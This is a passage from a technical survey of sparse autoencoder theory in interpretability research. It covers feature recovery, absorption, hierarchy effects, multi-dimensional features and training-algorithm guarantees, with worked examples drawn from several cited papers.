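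If the $i$-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-2}$, the theorem guarantees recovery of a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{\hat p}$. If the constant is 1, that is 128 features for a dictionary with 16,384 latents. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations and do not consider the bound tight. The theorem's assumptions matter more than the size of the bound. Whenever one feature is active, every other feature must have at least some fixed probability of being inactive, and the density of the coefficients must be bounded above and below. The learned dictionary must also satisfy the isometry condition and use a suitable $k$.

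Their experiments used two text-embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, and TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. The theory predicts that features in a small SAE persist in every larger one. Of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% for one model and 69% for the other had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger sizes. The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts share features. Between such SAEs, 26 to 59% of atoms matched, compared with at most 15%, and usually 1% or less, of principal components.

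These results are evidence against the view that SAE features are arbitrary, but weaker evidence that the features are atomic. A cosine of 0.7 allows matched directions to be about 45 degrees apart, and a direction that merges features would pass both tests if every SAE learned it. Between a quarter and three quarters of the atoms also went unmatched, although the theory predicts this for rare features.

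### Features that occur together

Real activations violate several conditions of these theorems, most clearly the requirement that features appear in varied combinations. Levine singles out this requirement for the same reason. Exact sparsity also fails, but the theorems with noise allow small departures from it. Co-occurrence removes information that the proofs rely on. If a feature for potatoes is active only when a feature for food is, every support that contains potatoes also contains food, so intersecting supports never isolates potatoes.

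Such pairs are common. In their largest SAE for one of the embedding models, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of latents that behave like parent and child, among them food and potatoes, and music and jazz. Their third theorem extends the recovery principle to a simple hierarchy, in which each parent has two children and exactly one of them is active whenever the parent is. It guarantees latents that fire on nearly the right inputs, but drops the guarantee about directions. The reason is an identity. If $d_1$ is the parent's atom and $d_2$ the child's, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

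$$z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\, d_1 + z_2\,(d_2 - \lambda d_1).$$

The right-hand side uses the same number of atoms, and its coefficients are nonzero on the same inputs as long as the child never appears without the parent. So the atom for potatoes may point along potatoes minus any amount of food, and neither the reconstruction nor a limit on $k$ favors one version over another. The difference wouldn't affect using the latent to detect potatoes, but it would affect steering the model by adding the latent's direction to the activations.

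The theorem predicts that large SAEs have latents for parents as well as children. A latent for words starting with "a" did get worse as the SAEs grew and then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had the same $k$ as the largest, so it may have been caused by limiting the number of active latents too tightly. Absorption, where a parent latent fails to activate because a child latent activates instead, is a related effect.

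Features that nearly always occur together are identifiable in principle but hard to separate. Suppose one feature is active on one token in 10,000, and a second feature is missing in 1% of those cases. Then only one token in a million has the first feature without the second. A dataset of 500 million tokens contains about 500 such tokens, but if activations have length at most 1, failing on all of them raises a dictionary's population risk by at most $5\times10^{-7}$.

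How correlated the supports can be before recovery fails is an open problem. Levine states it in the form that matters for SAEs, with unit-length feature directions, noise and an L1 penalty. The problem is to determine when every minimiser recovers the true directions, and when it merges those that occur together, in terms of the sample size, the sparsity, the largest cosine between features and the correlations of their supports.

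## When the training objective itself prefers other features

A short calculation answers Levine's question for one kind of correlated support. If a specific feature occurs only together with a general one, the true directions do not minimize the L1 objective. This is true of the population risk, so more data does not change it.

### Absorption

Let $a$ and $b$ be orthogonal unit directions, as in the forum post *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*. Suppose $a$ represents "starts with S" and $b$ represents the word "short", so $b$ is active only when $a$ is. Nonzero activations then have two forms, $a$ and $a+b$. Two different two-atom dictionaries reconstruct both forms perfectly but have different L1 penalties.

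| Activation | Atoms $a$ and $b$ | Atoms $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| $a+b$ | 2 | $\sqrt2 \approx 1.414$ |

The dictionary with the joint atom has a lower training loss if "short" ever occurs. It also uses fewer active latents, so its L0 penalty would be lower too. Its latent for "starts with S" does not activate on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A Is for Absorption*, observed such gaps in latents that seemed to detect first letters, and named the effect feature absorption.

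With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, the optimal codes shrink slightly. The loss on $a+b$ is 0.190 for the true dictionary and 0.136 for the absorbing one. If $b$ is active on one token in a thousand, the population risks of the two dictionaries differ by about 0.00005.

Comparing two dictionaries proves only that the true one is not the minimum, but in this example we can also find the minimum. Atoms of length one satisfy $\|Dz\|_2 \le \|z\|_1$, so the code for a perfect reconstruction has an $\ell_1$ norm at least equal to the length of the activation. The absorbing dictionary attains this bound for both forms, so no dictionary of any size can reconstruct them perfectly with a smaller $\ell_1$ norm. This result depends on the strengths being fixed.

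Suppose instead that $x = s_a a + s_b b$ with varying strengths, and place the second atom at an angle $\theta$ from $a$. The reconstruction stays perfect as long as the coefficient of $a$, which is $s_a - s_b/\tan\theta$, does not become negative. The L1 cost is then

$$s_a + s_b\tan(\theta/2).$$

The true direction, at 90 degrees, has a factor of 1. If $b$ is never more than twice as strong as $a$, an atom at 63 degrees still reconstructs every input and lowers the factor to 0.62. The general latent still fires on most joint inputs, but more weakly. In the hierarchy of Peng and colleagues, a limit on $k$ left the child's direction undetermined, whereas the L1 penalty here selects an incorrect direction.

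The training objective falls steadily as the atom tilts away from 90 degrees, so the true dictionary is not even a local minimum. The atom tilts less if $b$ sometimes occurs alone, because a tilted atom reconstructs those inputs badly. If $b$ occurs alone with probability $p_1$ and together with $a$ with a much smaller probability $p_2$, the best tilt without a decoder offset is roughly $\lambda p_2/p_1$ radians. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and $p_2/p_1 = 0.1$, that is only 0.6 degrees, so severe absorption requires a nearly strict hierarchy.

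In statistical terms, the objective's preference comes from the prior it implies. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes sparse coding as a search for the most probable code under Gaussian noise and a prior that favours sparse codes. The L1 penalty is a sum over latents, so the corresponding prior treats them as independent. Features in a hierarchy are not independent, and absorption brings the codes closer to independence.

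### A predicted threshold

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a penalty weight at which a compact code's loss falls below that of a detailed one. They model a parent concept, such as fruit, as a unit direction $v$, and each child, such as apple or pear, as an atom $v + \alpha r_i$, where the $r_i$ are orthogonal to $v$ and to one another. When $s$ children are active, the activation is the sum of their atoms. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the number of active latents.

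Firing all $s$ child atoms leaves no error and costs $\lambda s$. Firing only $v$ leaves an error of $\alpha^2 s$ and costs $\lambda$. The parent alone is cheaper if

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 s}{s-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four. Here the children collapse into the parent, whereas in absorption the parent stops activating. Zhang and colleagues call both effects absorption, but note that their theorem does not predict the kind in which a latent fails to activate on some members of its concept.

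The theorem also leaves out some codes, such as those that use a single child atom when two children are active. If $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, a child atom with coefficient 1.8 then leaves an error of 0.45, while the parent atom leaves 0.5 with the same sparsity penalty. The child dictionary is therefore better on these activations at every $\lambda$ if its codes are optimal.

In synthetic data, the observed threshold was within 15% of the prediction in all 30 settings. This check compares the same two costs that the formula sets equal, so it mainly confirms that the most common number of active children can replace the whole distribution in the calculation. In a more informative test on trained TopK SAEs, the crossover was at most one step in $k$ from the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

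The preregistered test failed on Pythia-160M. Zhang and colleagues had required a correlation of $-0.6$ or below between the estimated threshold and how often one latent dominates a word family, but they found $+0.41$, which they traced to the size of the families. They then developed a different measure based on decoder directions and froze it before scoring new families. It gave correlations of $-0.61$ at layer 6 and $-0.91$ at layer 11, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce them. This supports some link between hierarchy and decoder geometry, but the measure differs between the two layers and was developed after the first test failed.

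Trained SAEs may also learn neither the true features nor the merged ones. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, fitted 200 ReLU SAEs to synthetic activations with 256 features in 64 dimensions. The share of features in parent–child pairs ranged from none to all. No SAE recovered the full dictionary, and none contained a merged atom by a strict criterion. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. So calculating the minimisers of the training objective does not predict what a particular training run will produce.

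### Merging, splitting and the order of selection

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* traces several failures to the population objective, without blaming the optimiser or finite data. Its central quantity is how much of the residual projects onto a direction above the sparsity threshold. For the L1 loss this has a simple form. If $r$ is the residual that the current latents leave, adding an atom $u$ and keeping all other coefficients fixed lowers the population risk by

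$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\langle u, r\rangle - \lambda,\,0)^2\big].$$

In a simple example, two orthogonal features $a$ and $b$ each occur alone with probability $p_1$ and occur together with probability $p_2$, always at strength 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first atom reduces the training objective more along $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ than along $a$ when $p_2$ exceeds $0.28\,p_1$. So a feature gets its own atom, rather than being merged with another, when it mostly occurs alone. The paper calls this sort of condition single-feature event dominance.

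In this account, merging and splitting are properties of the objective, while absorption depends on the order in which latents form. If the latent for $a$ already exists, it fires at $1-\lambda$ on $a+b$ and leaves the residual $b + \lambda a$, so the atom that removes the most of this residual points partly along $a$. If another run starts with the merged direction, the residual is different, and so is the best next atom. Two random seeds can therefore produce different features even though both runs minimise the same population objective.

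The paper also separates recovering a feature's direction from recovering its activation pattern, and the absorbing dictionary shows why. The first latent's atom has exactly the direction $a$, but the latent does not fire on half of the forms in which $a$ is present. The second latent fires exactly when $b$ is present, but its atom is 45 degrees away from $b$. The first latent would therefore do well on a score based on cosine similarity and poorly on one based on when latents fire, and the second would do the reverse.

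### Conditions that hold for any data

All these examples assume a model of the data. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, instead derives conditions that every local optimum of L1 dictionary learning must satisfy for any activations. The analysis assumes that the codes are non-negative and optimal, the atoms have length one and the decoder has an offset.

For two latents the main condition is easy to state. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their atoms, and write $\bar z_2$ for the mean of the second coefficient, which we assume is sometimes zero. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest values that

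$$\frac{z_2 - \bar z_2}{\bar z_2}$$

takes on activations where the first latent is off. The same must hold with the two latents exchanged. For more latents, a convex hull replaces the interval.

If a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does, it is always off when "dog" is off, so the fraction is always $-1$ and the condition requires $\cos\theta = 1$. The pair therefore cannot occur at an optimum unless the two atoms are identical. Splitting "dog" into separate breeds removes the violation, and so does absorption, which turns the general latent into "dog, but not a labrador". Independent sparse features satisfy the condition at any angle, because each still covers its full range while the other is off.

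Dorrell tested about 14 million ordered pairs of latents, drawn from 3,700 latents of a ReLU SAE fitted to layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and found no violations of the conditions on the training dataset. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed code, French and German text, or activations from other layers, so the conditions are not trivially true. They are necessary but not sufficient, and they apply to L1 dictionary learning with optimal codes. Peng and colleagues found many parent–child pairs in SAEs that used TopK instead, so their result doesn't contradict the conditions.

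If an SAE has latents for dog breeds but none for dogs in general, the language model may still represent dogs in general, because the training objective would remove the general latent even if the model did.

Adding latents does not bring the process to a natural end. As in the absorption example, the lowest-loss way to reconstruct an activation is with a single atom pointing at it. Dorrell shows that a sufficiently wide dictionary has an optimum with one atom per activation, with two exceptions. Activations on the same ray from the decoder's offset can share an atom, and activations within $\lambda$ of the offset need none. At a local optimum, adding another latent lowers the loss as long as some residual is longer than $\lambda$. For activations that vary continuously in direction, the true number of features plays no special role in this limit.

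### Shrinking and vanishing features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler objective. It models an activation as $x = D_0 s$, where the columns of $D_0$ are the true features and the entries of $s$ are their strengths, which are independent and often zero. The SAE has no biases and uses the decoder's transpose as its encoder, so its code is $z = \max(0, D^\top x)$. The loss is the expected squared error, with no sparsity penalty.

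Their main theorem concerns true directions that form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in small models of superposition. It states that $D = D_0$ is then optimal if the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features. The codes are still wrong in general:

$$z = \max(0,\, D_0^\top D_0\, s).$$

In one example, the true directions are $e_1$, $e_2$ and $-e_2$, with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$ and the code is $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$. The strongest feature has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2 and the third is missing. No method could recover the original strengths from this activation, because it contains only the difference between the strengths of the two opposite features.

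The other example uses three directions at 120 degrees, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder outputs the code $(0.3, 0, 0)$, which omits two of the three features. Here part of the loss comes from the encoder, since the code $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ would reconstruct the activation exactly with the same atoms.

This example also shows a problem with the theorem. Four latents along $e_1$, $-e_1$, $e_2$ and $-e_2$ reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly, but the three true directions do not, so the true dictionary stops being optimal as soon as there is room for a fourth latent. The published proof shows only that the average residual is zero, a first-order condition that does not establish a minimum. In $m$ dimensions, $2m$ latents along the positive and negative axes are enough for zero error, so minimizing this loss without a sparsity term gives no reason to expect a wide SAE to learn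 the true features.

Cui and colleagues prove a positive result for extremely sparse features. As the probability that a feature is zero approaches 1, activations with two active features become negligible, and the true dictionary becomes optimal. It is the only optimum, up to the order of its features, if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. For ReLU, the theorem requires that no two true directions have a positive inner product. At most $2m$ directions in $m$ dimensions can satisfy this, or 1,536 for GPT-2 small, so the theorem allows only mild superposition. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also derives conditions under which global minima recover the true features, but finds spurious minima in the same loss landscape.

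For features that are less sparse, Cui and colleagues propose to weight the coordinates of the activation in the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^m \gamma_i^2\,(x_i - \hat x_i)^2 .$$

The idea comes from an identity. Write $e = s - z$ for the error in the codes and $\Gamma$ for the diagonal matrix of weights. At $D = D_0$, the weighted loss differs from the squared error in the codes by the average of

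$$e^\top\big(D_0^\top\Gamma^2 D_0 - I\big)\,e .$$

Giving less weight to coordinates that many features share reduces the interference terms in the bracket. Since $D_0$ is unknown, Cui and colleagues use a coordinate's variance as a sign that few features share it, and give such coordinates more weight.

In synthetic data, the weighted SAE estimated the true strengths better when features were not very sparse. On Pythia-160M, weighting raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers, with gains ranging from 0.8 to 6.9. The score measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent fires, so a higher score suggests that the latents are more coherent, but does not show that they match the model's features.

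### Features with several dimensions

Days and months, which seem to lie on circles, raise a different difficulty, because no single direction is the true one. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how many atoms a feature needs if it fills part of a $d$-dimensional subspace. Suppose that its activations have length $t$, that every one must have an error of at most $\epsilon$, and that at most $k < d$ atoms may be active. The number of atoms is then at least

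$$C\,(t/\epsilon)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and how much of the subspace the feature fills. For fixed $k$ and $\epsilon$, the power grows exponentially with $d$. For a full circle and $k = 1$ we can count exactly. An error of 1% takes 158 atoms if coefficients may be negative, and twice as many if they may not. For $d = 6$ and $k = 1$, the power is already $10^{10}$.

Once $k$ reaches $d$, however, $d$ atoms reconstruct the whole subspace exactly. An SAE with $k = 64$ can therefore reconstruct a circle without splitting it, although other features count toward the same limit of 64 active atoms.

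The L1 penalty favors splitting even then. With two orthogonal atoms in the plane, the code for a point at angle $\phi$ on the unit circle has L1 norm $|\cos\phi| + |\sin\phi|$, which averages 1.27. An atom pointing at that point would reduce the norm to 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any other direction from the subspace to an orthonormal basis lowers the L1 risk if $\lambda < t/\sqrt d$. For most points, the optimal basis code leaves a residual with entries $\pm\lambda$. Where the signs match, the inner product of this residual with an extra atom with coordinates $c$ is $\lambda\|c\|_1$. This exceeds $\lambda$ unless the atom is one of the basis directions, so using the new atom lowers the objective. The proof does not cover TopK.

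The subspace-aware SAE gives each feature a group of decoder columns instead of one. It keeps the groups whose codes have the largest norms and does not penalize using several coordinates within a group. It does penalize the nuclear norm of each group's map from activation to reconstruction, which discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. For a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, if the groups are large enough and the penalty is small enough, every global minimum of the new objective uses one group that spans exactly the feature's subspace.

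Dalili and Mahdavi also compare sample sizes. To estimate the subspace to within $\epsilon$ with failure probability $\alpha$, it suffices that

$$n \ge 128\,d^2\log(2m/\alpha)\,\frac{t^2}{\epsilon^2} .$$

A dictionary that splits the feature into $N$ atoms with $k = 1$ needs on the order of $N\log N$ activations before each atom has at least one example. The required sample size is therefore polynomial in $d$ for the subspace but grows exponentially for the split dictionary, because $N$ does.

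In low dimensions the two formulas give the opposite ranking. For a circle in 768 dimensions, with an error of 1% and 95% confidence, the first formula gives 53 million activations and the second about 1,260. The first number is sufficient but far larger than necessary, because the model has no noise and any $d$ linearly independent activations span the subspace exactly. Estimating subspaces therefore does have an advantage in this model, and a larger one than the theorem indicates. With noise and other active features, neither formula applies without changes.

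Dalili and Mahdavi compared grouped and ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small, using 24,576 decoder columns and about 120 active coordinates. The grouped SAE had a full absorption rate of 8.7% on the first-letter task, compared with 21.4% for the best ordinary SAE. One group predicted which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for up to six ordinary latents. The grouped SAE's reconstructions were worse, and substituting them into the model lost 1.3% on the customary scale, compared with 0.3 to 0.4% for the ordinary SAEs. The groups were also harder to describe in words.

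Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE design builds in assumptions about the geometry of concepts, and that SAEs miss concepts that violate those assumptions. A subspace-aware SAE replaces one such assumption with a weaker one.

### The wrong sparsity or the wrong width

Nobody knows how many features are active on a token, so developers choose $k$ by other criteria. A small example with four orthonormal features shows the effect of a wrong choice. Every activation is the sum of two features, with all six pairs equally likely. With $k = 2$, the four true atoms reconstruct every activation.

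With $k = 1$, a dictionary of the true features always misses one of the two active features, for a squared error of 1. If the four features are arranged in a circle and the atoms are instead the normalised sums of neighbours, four of the six pairs have no error and the other two have an error of 1.5, for an average of 0.5. The optimal dictionary therefore does not consist of the true features, even though it has the right number of atoms.

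Setting $k$ too high causes a different problem. Suppose the strengths vary, $k = 3$, and we replace the feature $d_4$ by $(d_4 - d_1)/\sqrt2$. Whenever $d_4$ is active, the SAE can use its spare latent to add back the missing $d_1$ component, so the error is still zero. This dictionary therefore has the same loss as the true one, even though one atom is 45 degrees off.

For features with several dimensions, too small a $k$ causes splitting. When Dalili and Mahdavi halved the number of active latents from 64 to 32 in synthetic data with 16-dimensional features, the number of atoms that made up 90% of a feature's reconstruction rose from about 32 to 647. For four-dimensional features, that number stayed near 8.

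An SAE can reconstruct activations better without learning the true features. *SynthSAEBench* reports that SAEs with a more expressive encoder, which selects latents one at a time by matching pursuit, did this by exploiting the noise from overlapping features.

An SAE with fewer latents than features must leave some out, and whether that harms the others depends on how the features occur. Suppose one latent must cover both the general feature $a$ and the specific feature $b$ from the first example, without a penalty. The best atom tilts from $a$ towards $b$ by 6 degrees if $b$ accompanies a tenth of the occurrences of $a$, and by 32 degrees if it accompanies half. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso studied how correlated features damage narrow SAEs, an effect they call feature hedging. Dorrell's conditions for residuals agree with the example. Leaving out a feature does not disturb the dictionary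 if that feature varies freely while each latent is off, but leaving out a child of a represented feature does.

Extra width can help even when the SAE already has one latent per true feature. In Plascencia's experiment with 256 true features, doubling the SAE from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of features with a close match from 0.1% to 3.6%. This helped more than any change in the penalty or the hierarchy, but it still left almost all features unmatched.

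### Errors relative to a target

One reply is that a merged or split latent is not wrong in itself. Shi and colleagues require anyone who claims that a recovered feature has some property to name the reference for that property. In synthetic data, the reference is the dictionary that generated the activations. For a language model, there may be no fact that makes "dog" the feature and "labrador" only a part of it.

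One can describe splitting without such a reference by comparing two SAEs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models a latent in one SAE whose inputs are divided among several latents in another, all with the same decoder direction. If the latent is split into four equal parts, each part has an activation similarity of 0.5 with the original, but their sum equals it exactly. A one-to-one comparison would therefore show four poor matches even though nothing is missing. Similarly, Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* argues that a group of latents can jointly represent a curved feature that no single latent contains.

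The absorbing dictionary suits some uses and not others. It is better for compressing activations. A team can also detect every word that starts with S by combining the two latents, provided it knows that they belong together. An alarm on the general latent alone misses every occurrence of "short". Steering fails in another way, because adding the second atom to an activation to promote $b$ promotes $a$ equally. Detection and steering both target a concept that somebody named in advance, and the training objective contains no information about that concept.

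## What is proved about the dictionary that non-convex training reaches

Because the uniform deviation bound holds for all dictionaries at once, it covers whichever one training stops at, including a local minimum, but does not identify which one that is. Training loss predicts loss on new activations as well for a dictionary full of merged features as for the true dictionary. The effect of the search appears only in the optimisation gap $\rho$, which no covering argument bounds.

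The bound implies that more data can remove only shallow local minima. Suppose training is stuck at a dictionary $D$, and every path from there to a lower loss crosses a point where the empirical risk is more than $2\eta$ above its value at $D$, where $\eta$ is the uniform deviation. The population risk at that point is then also higher than at $D$, so the barrier is not an accident of the sample, and more data will not remove it.

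### Convex in each half

The smallest example has one atom $d$ and one coefficient $z$, both numbers, and the loss $\frac12(1-dz)^2$. This loss is convex in each variable when the other is fixed, but it is not jointly convex, because $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both have zero loss while their midpoint $(0,0)$ has a loss of $\frac12$. The gradient is also zero at the midpoint, so gradient descent started exactly there would never move.

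Dictionary learning with an L1 penalty has the same structure. It is convex in the codes for a fixed dictionary and convex in the dictionary for fixed codes, if we let atoms be shorter than 1. (A hard limit on $k$ is not convex even in the codes, and in an SAE the ReLU makes the loss non-convex in the encoder even when the decoder is fixed.)

Reordering the atoms gives further minima. With $k=1$ and activations $e_1$ and $e_2$, the dictionaries $(e_1,e_2)$ and $(e_2,e_1)$ both have zero loss. Their average, two copies of $(e_1+e_2)/2$, has a loss of 0.25. For 16,384 atoms, the number of orderings has almost 62,000 digits. Any of these orderings would do, but the loss landscape must have ridges between them, and a search can end on a ridge or in a worse valley.

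### Classical algorithms with guarantees

Several algorithms provably find the true dictionary when the data are generated from random sparse codes. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) treat a square, invertible dictionary, for which each coefficient is a linear combination of the activation's coordinates. Across the sample, the true coefficients are also the sparsest such combinations, so a series of linear programs can find them without a starting guess. When there are more atoms than dimensions, the coefficients are no longer linear combinations of the coordinates, so the method does not apply to a wide SAE.

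Agarwal and colleagues allow more atoms than dimensions. They alternate between computing L1 codes for the current dictionary and updating the dictionary by least squares with those codes fixed. Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra (2015) analyse an algorithm closer to an SAE. It computes codes in a single pass, multiplying the activation by $D^\top$ and zeroing every entry below a threshold, then updates $D$ with a gradient-like step.

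| | Dictionary | Active atoms $k$, at most of order | Starting point | Activations, order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spielman, Wang and Wright | $p = m$, invertible | $\sqrt m$ | none | $m^2\log^2 m$ |
| Agarwal and colleagues | incoherent | $m^{1/9}$ | atoms within order $1/k^2$ | $p^2\log p$ |
| Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra | cosines at most $\mu/\sqrt m$, $p$ within a constant multiple of $m$ | $\sqrt m/(\mu\log m)$ | atoms within order $1/\log m$ | $pk$, up to logarithms |

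For $p = 16{,}384$ and $k = 64$, the result in the last row requires only about a million activations. Its sparsity condition is harder to meet, because with randomly drawn atoms in 2,304 dimensions it limits $k$ to about 1, ignoring constants. The starting point is also an obstacle. At $k = 64$, a starting distance of $1/k^2$ is an angle of 0.014 degrees, while the nearest of 16,384 random atoms is typically 85 degrees from a given feature. Both papers on wide dictionaries use separate procedures to find a good starting point, but SAE training normally does not.

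### Recovery from random weights

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that an SAE training algorithm can recover features starting from random weights, to their knowledge the first such guarantee. They observe that a latent that has learned a feature fires exactly as often as the feature occurs, and ask whether forcing a latent to fire at about that rate makes it learn the feature.

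In the model, an activation is a non-negative combination of at most $k$ of $p_0$ true features. The conditions are asymptotic, for growing $p_0$.

- The limit $k$ stays constant, and the squared strengths in each activation sum to 1.
- When a feature is present, its average strength does not shrink towards zero.
- Among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contains any particular other feature is much smaller than $1/\sqrt{p_0}$.
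- The cosines between features go to zero.

The third condition is severe. With 16,384 features, $1/\sqrt{p_0}$ is 0.8%, so each feature must appear in well under 0.8% of any other feature's occurrences. Features for potatoes and food would violate this, because the food feature occurs every time the potato feature does.

The 2025 version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* also defines what it means for such data to determine the features. The true features are $\varepsilon$-identifiable if every other set of features that reproduces the same activations and meets the same conditions can be divided into separate groups, one for each true feature, such that a non-negative combination of each group has a cosine of at least $1-\varepsilon$ with its true feature. This definition allows feature splitting and doesn't require knowing $p_0$ in advance. Under the four conditions, and with at least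 $p_0$ activations, the data determine some set of features in this sense, with an $\varepsilon$ that goes to zero. Averaging all activations that contain a given feature shows why rare co-occurrence helps. That feature adds up, while the others, each present in only a tiny share of those activations, nearly average out.

### Group bias adaptation

The algorithm has no sparsity penalty. It controls how often latents fire by moving their biases.

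1. Divide the latents into groups and give each group a target firing frequency. The targets form a geometric sequence, for instance from 50% of activations down to 0.1% or 0.01%.
2. Train the weights on the reconstruction error alone with a standard optimiser, which leaves the biases untouched. For each latent, keep count of how often it fires and record its largest value before the ReLU.
3. After a set number of activations, compare each latent's firing frequency with its target. If it fires too often, lower its bias by 1% of its own largest recorded value. If it hardly fires at all, raise its bias by 1% of the group's average largest value.
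4. Keep every bias between $-1$ and 0, clear the records and continue training.

If a latent fires less often than its target frequency but is not close to dead, its bias stays the same, so the target acts only as an upper limit on how often the latent fires.

In synthetic data with three active features per activation, Chen and colleagues varied the firing frequency directly. With 128 features, latents recovered them over a wide range of frequencies above the features' own. With 65,536 features the range narrowed to a thin band, which became thinner still in fewer dimensions. They call this effect neuron resonance. If $\nu$ is a feature's frequency and $q$ the latent's, the band from their theory is roughly

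$$\nu \;\lesssim\; q \;\lesssim\; \min\{\sqrt{\nu},\; m\nu\},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound $m\nu$ takes over when $m < \sqrt{p_0}$. Chen and colleagues expect language models to be in this narrow regime because they have many more features than dimensions. By their own formula that is not enough. In 2,304 dimensions, the narrow regime begins at about 5.3 million features.

### The recovery theorem

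The theorem covers a simplified algorithm with one group of latents. For its simplest form, assume that every activation contains exactly $k$ randomly chosen features at equal strength and that the features are Gaussian random vectors. Let $\epsilon$ and $\varsigma$ be small positive constants. The conditions on the number of latents and their firing frequency are

$$p \gtrsim p_0\, q^{-k/(1-\epsilon)^2}, \qquad \frac1{p_0} \lesssim q \lesssim \min\Big\{p_0^{-(1+1/k)/2},\; p_0^{-2(1+\epsilon)^2/k},\; \frac{m^{1-\varsigma}}{p_0}\Big\}.$$

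If the learning rate is at least of order $1/(qn)$, then with probability at least $1-p_0^{-4\epsilon}$, every feature has a latent whose cosine similarity with it is close to 1 within $1/\varsigma$ steps.

The proof follows a single latent. Among many random latents, a few start out slightly aligned with a given feature by luck, and one of them is only weakly aligned with all the others. That latent fires a little more often when its feature is present. Each step moves it towards a weighted average of the activations on which it fires, so the alignment grows. Write $\alpha_t$ for the cosine after $t$ steps. Leaving out noise and logarithmic factors, the recursion is

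$$\frac1{\alpha_t} \le 1 + \frac{q}{\nu m}\cdot\frac1{\alpha_{t-1}} .$$

When $m = 2{,}304$ and a latent fires ten times as often as its feature occurs, a starting cosine of $1/48$ rises to 0.83 after one step and 0.995 after two. If the latent fires much more often than that, irrelevant activations dominate the average and the cosine stops growing, which is why there is an upper limit of $m\nu$.

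Chen and colleagues make the latents independent of one another by letting the SAE's output shrink to almost zero. The residual is then the whole activation, so the latents never compete and the analysed SAE never reconstructs anything. The proof also replaces ReLU with a smooth version, omits the decoder's offset and keeps the bias fixed, so it does not cover bias adaptation.

Treating latents as independent requires a very wide dictionary. For $k=3$, the width must be about $p_0^3$ even at the most favourable frequency, which is 4 trillion latents for 16,384 features. The theorem treats $k$ as a constant, but substituting $k=64$ gives a width of $10^{141}$. For $k \le 2$ the range of allowed frequencies is empty, which must be an artefact of the proof, since fewer active features should make the problem easier. In simulations with 384 features, 1,024 latents were enough. Chen and colleagues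 explain that once a real SAE has learned a feature, the feature disappears from the residual and other latents stop moving towards it, an effect the theorem does not capture.

The theorem states no separate sample size, but its co-occurrence condition implies one. If a feature occurs $c$ times and even one of those activations also contains some other feature, the co-occurrence share is at least $1/c$. So $c$ has to be much larger than $\sqrt{p_0}$, which is 128 for 16,384 features. A feature active on one token in $10^8$ reaches 128 occurrences only after about 13 billion tokens.

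Such a feature would also violate another condition. The general version allows features to vary in strength and frequency, but every feature's frequency must be within logarithmic factors of the most common one's. Using several groups of latents does not relax this condition, because the condition concerns the data. The support for using groups is experimental and comes from a simulation in which half of the features were rarer than the rest. One group began to lose the rare features when they were less than 0.3 times as frequent as the others, while four groups still found many of them when they were less than 0.1 times as frequent.

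### Which assumptions the activations can confirm

Most of these conditions concern the true features and their strengths, which nobody can observe in a language model. Chen and colleagues call the condition on cosines hard to verify. Co-occurrence and cosines are easy to measure among learned latents, but the latents may differ from the true features. If the latents are used as a proxy, the many parent–child pairs that Peng and colleagues found suggest that the theorem's conditions are not met.

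The model predicts that with 16,384 equally frequent Gaussian features in 2,304 dimensions, the variance of the activations spreads almost evenly, and no direction carries more than about 0.1% of it. In Gemma 2 2B, Delisle and Tan found a direction that carried 78%. Removing outlier tokens may correct much of this mismatch, so anyone relying on the theorem should at least check the variances after preprocessing. The model also requires activations of equal length, which is easier to satisfy because each activation can be divided by its length.

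### Results on language models

Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using roughly 100 million tokens. At equal sparsity, the grouped algorithm reconstructed about as well as TopK and clearly better than an L1 penalty or a single group. Across six random seeds, 0.37% of the grouped algorithm's latents had a counterpart in another run with a cosine above 0.9, compared with 0.32% for TopK. The advantage is consistent, but both percentages are tiny, and the L1 SAEs were more consistent across seeds than either by most of the criteria used. If the grouped algorithm reliably recovered the model's features, far more latents should match.

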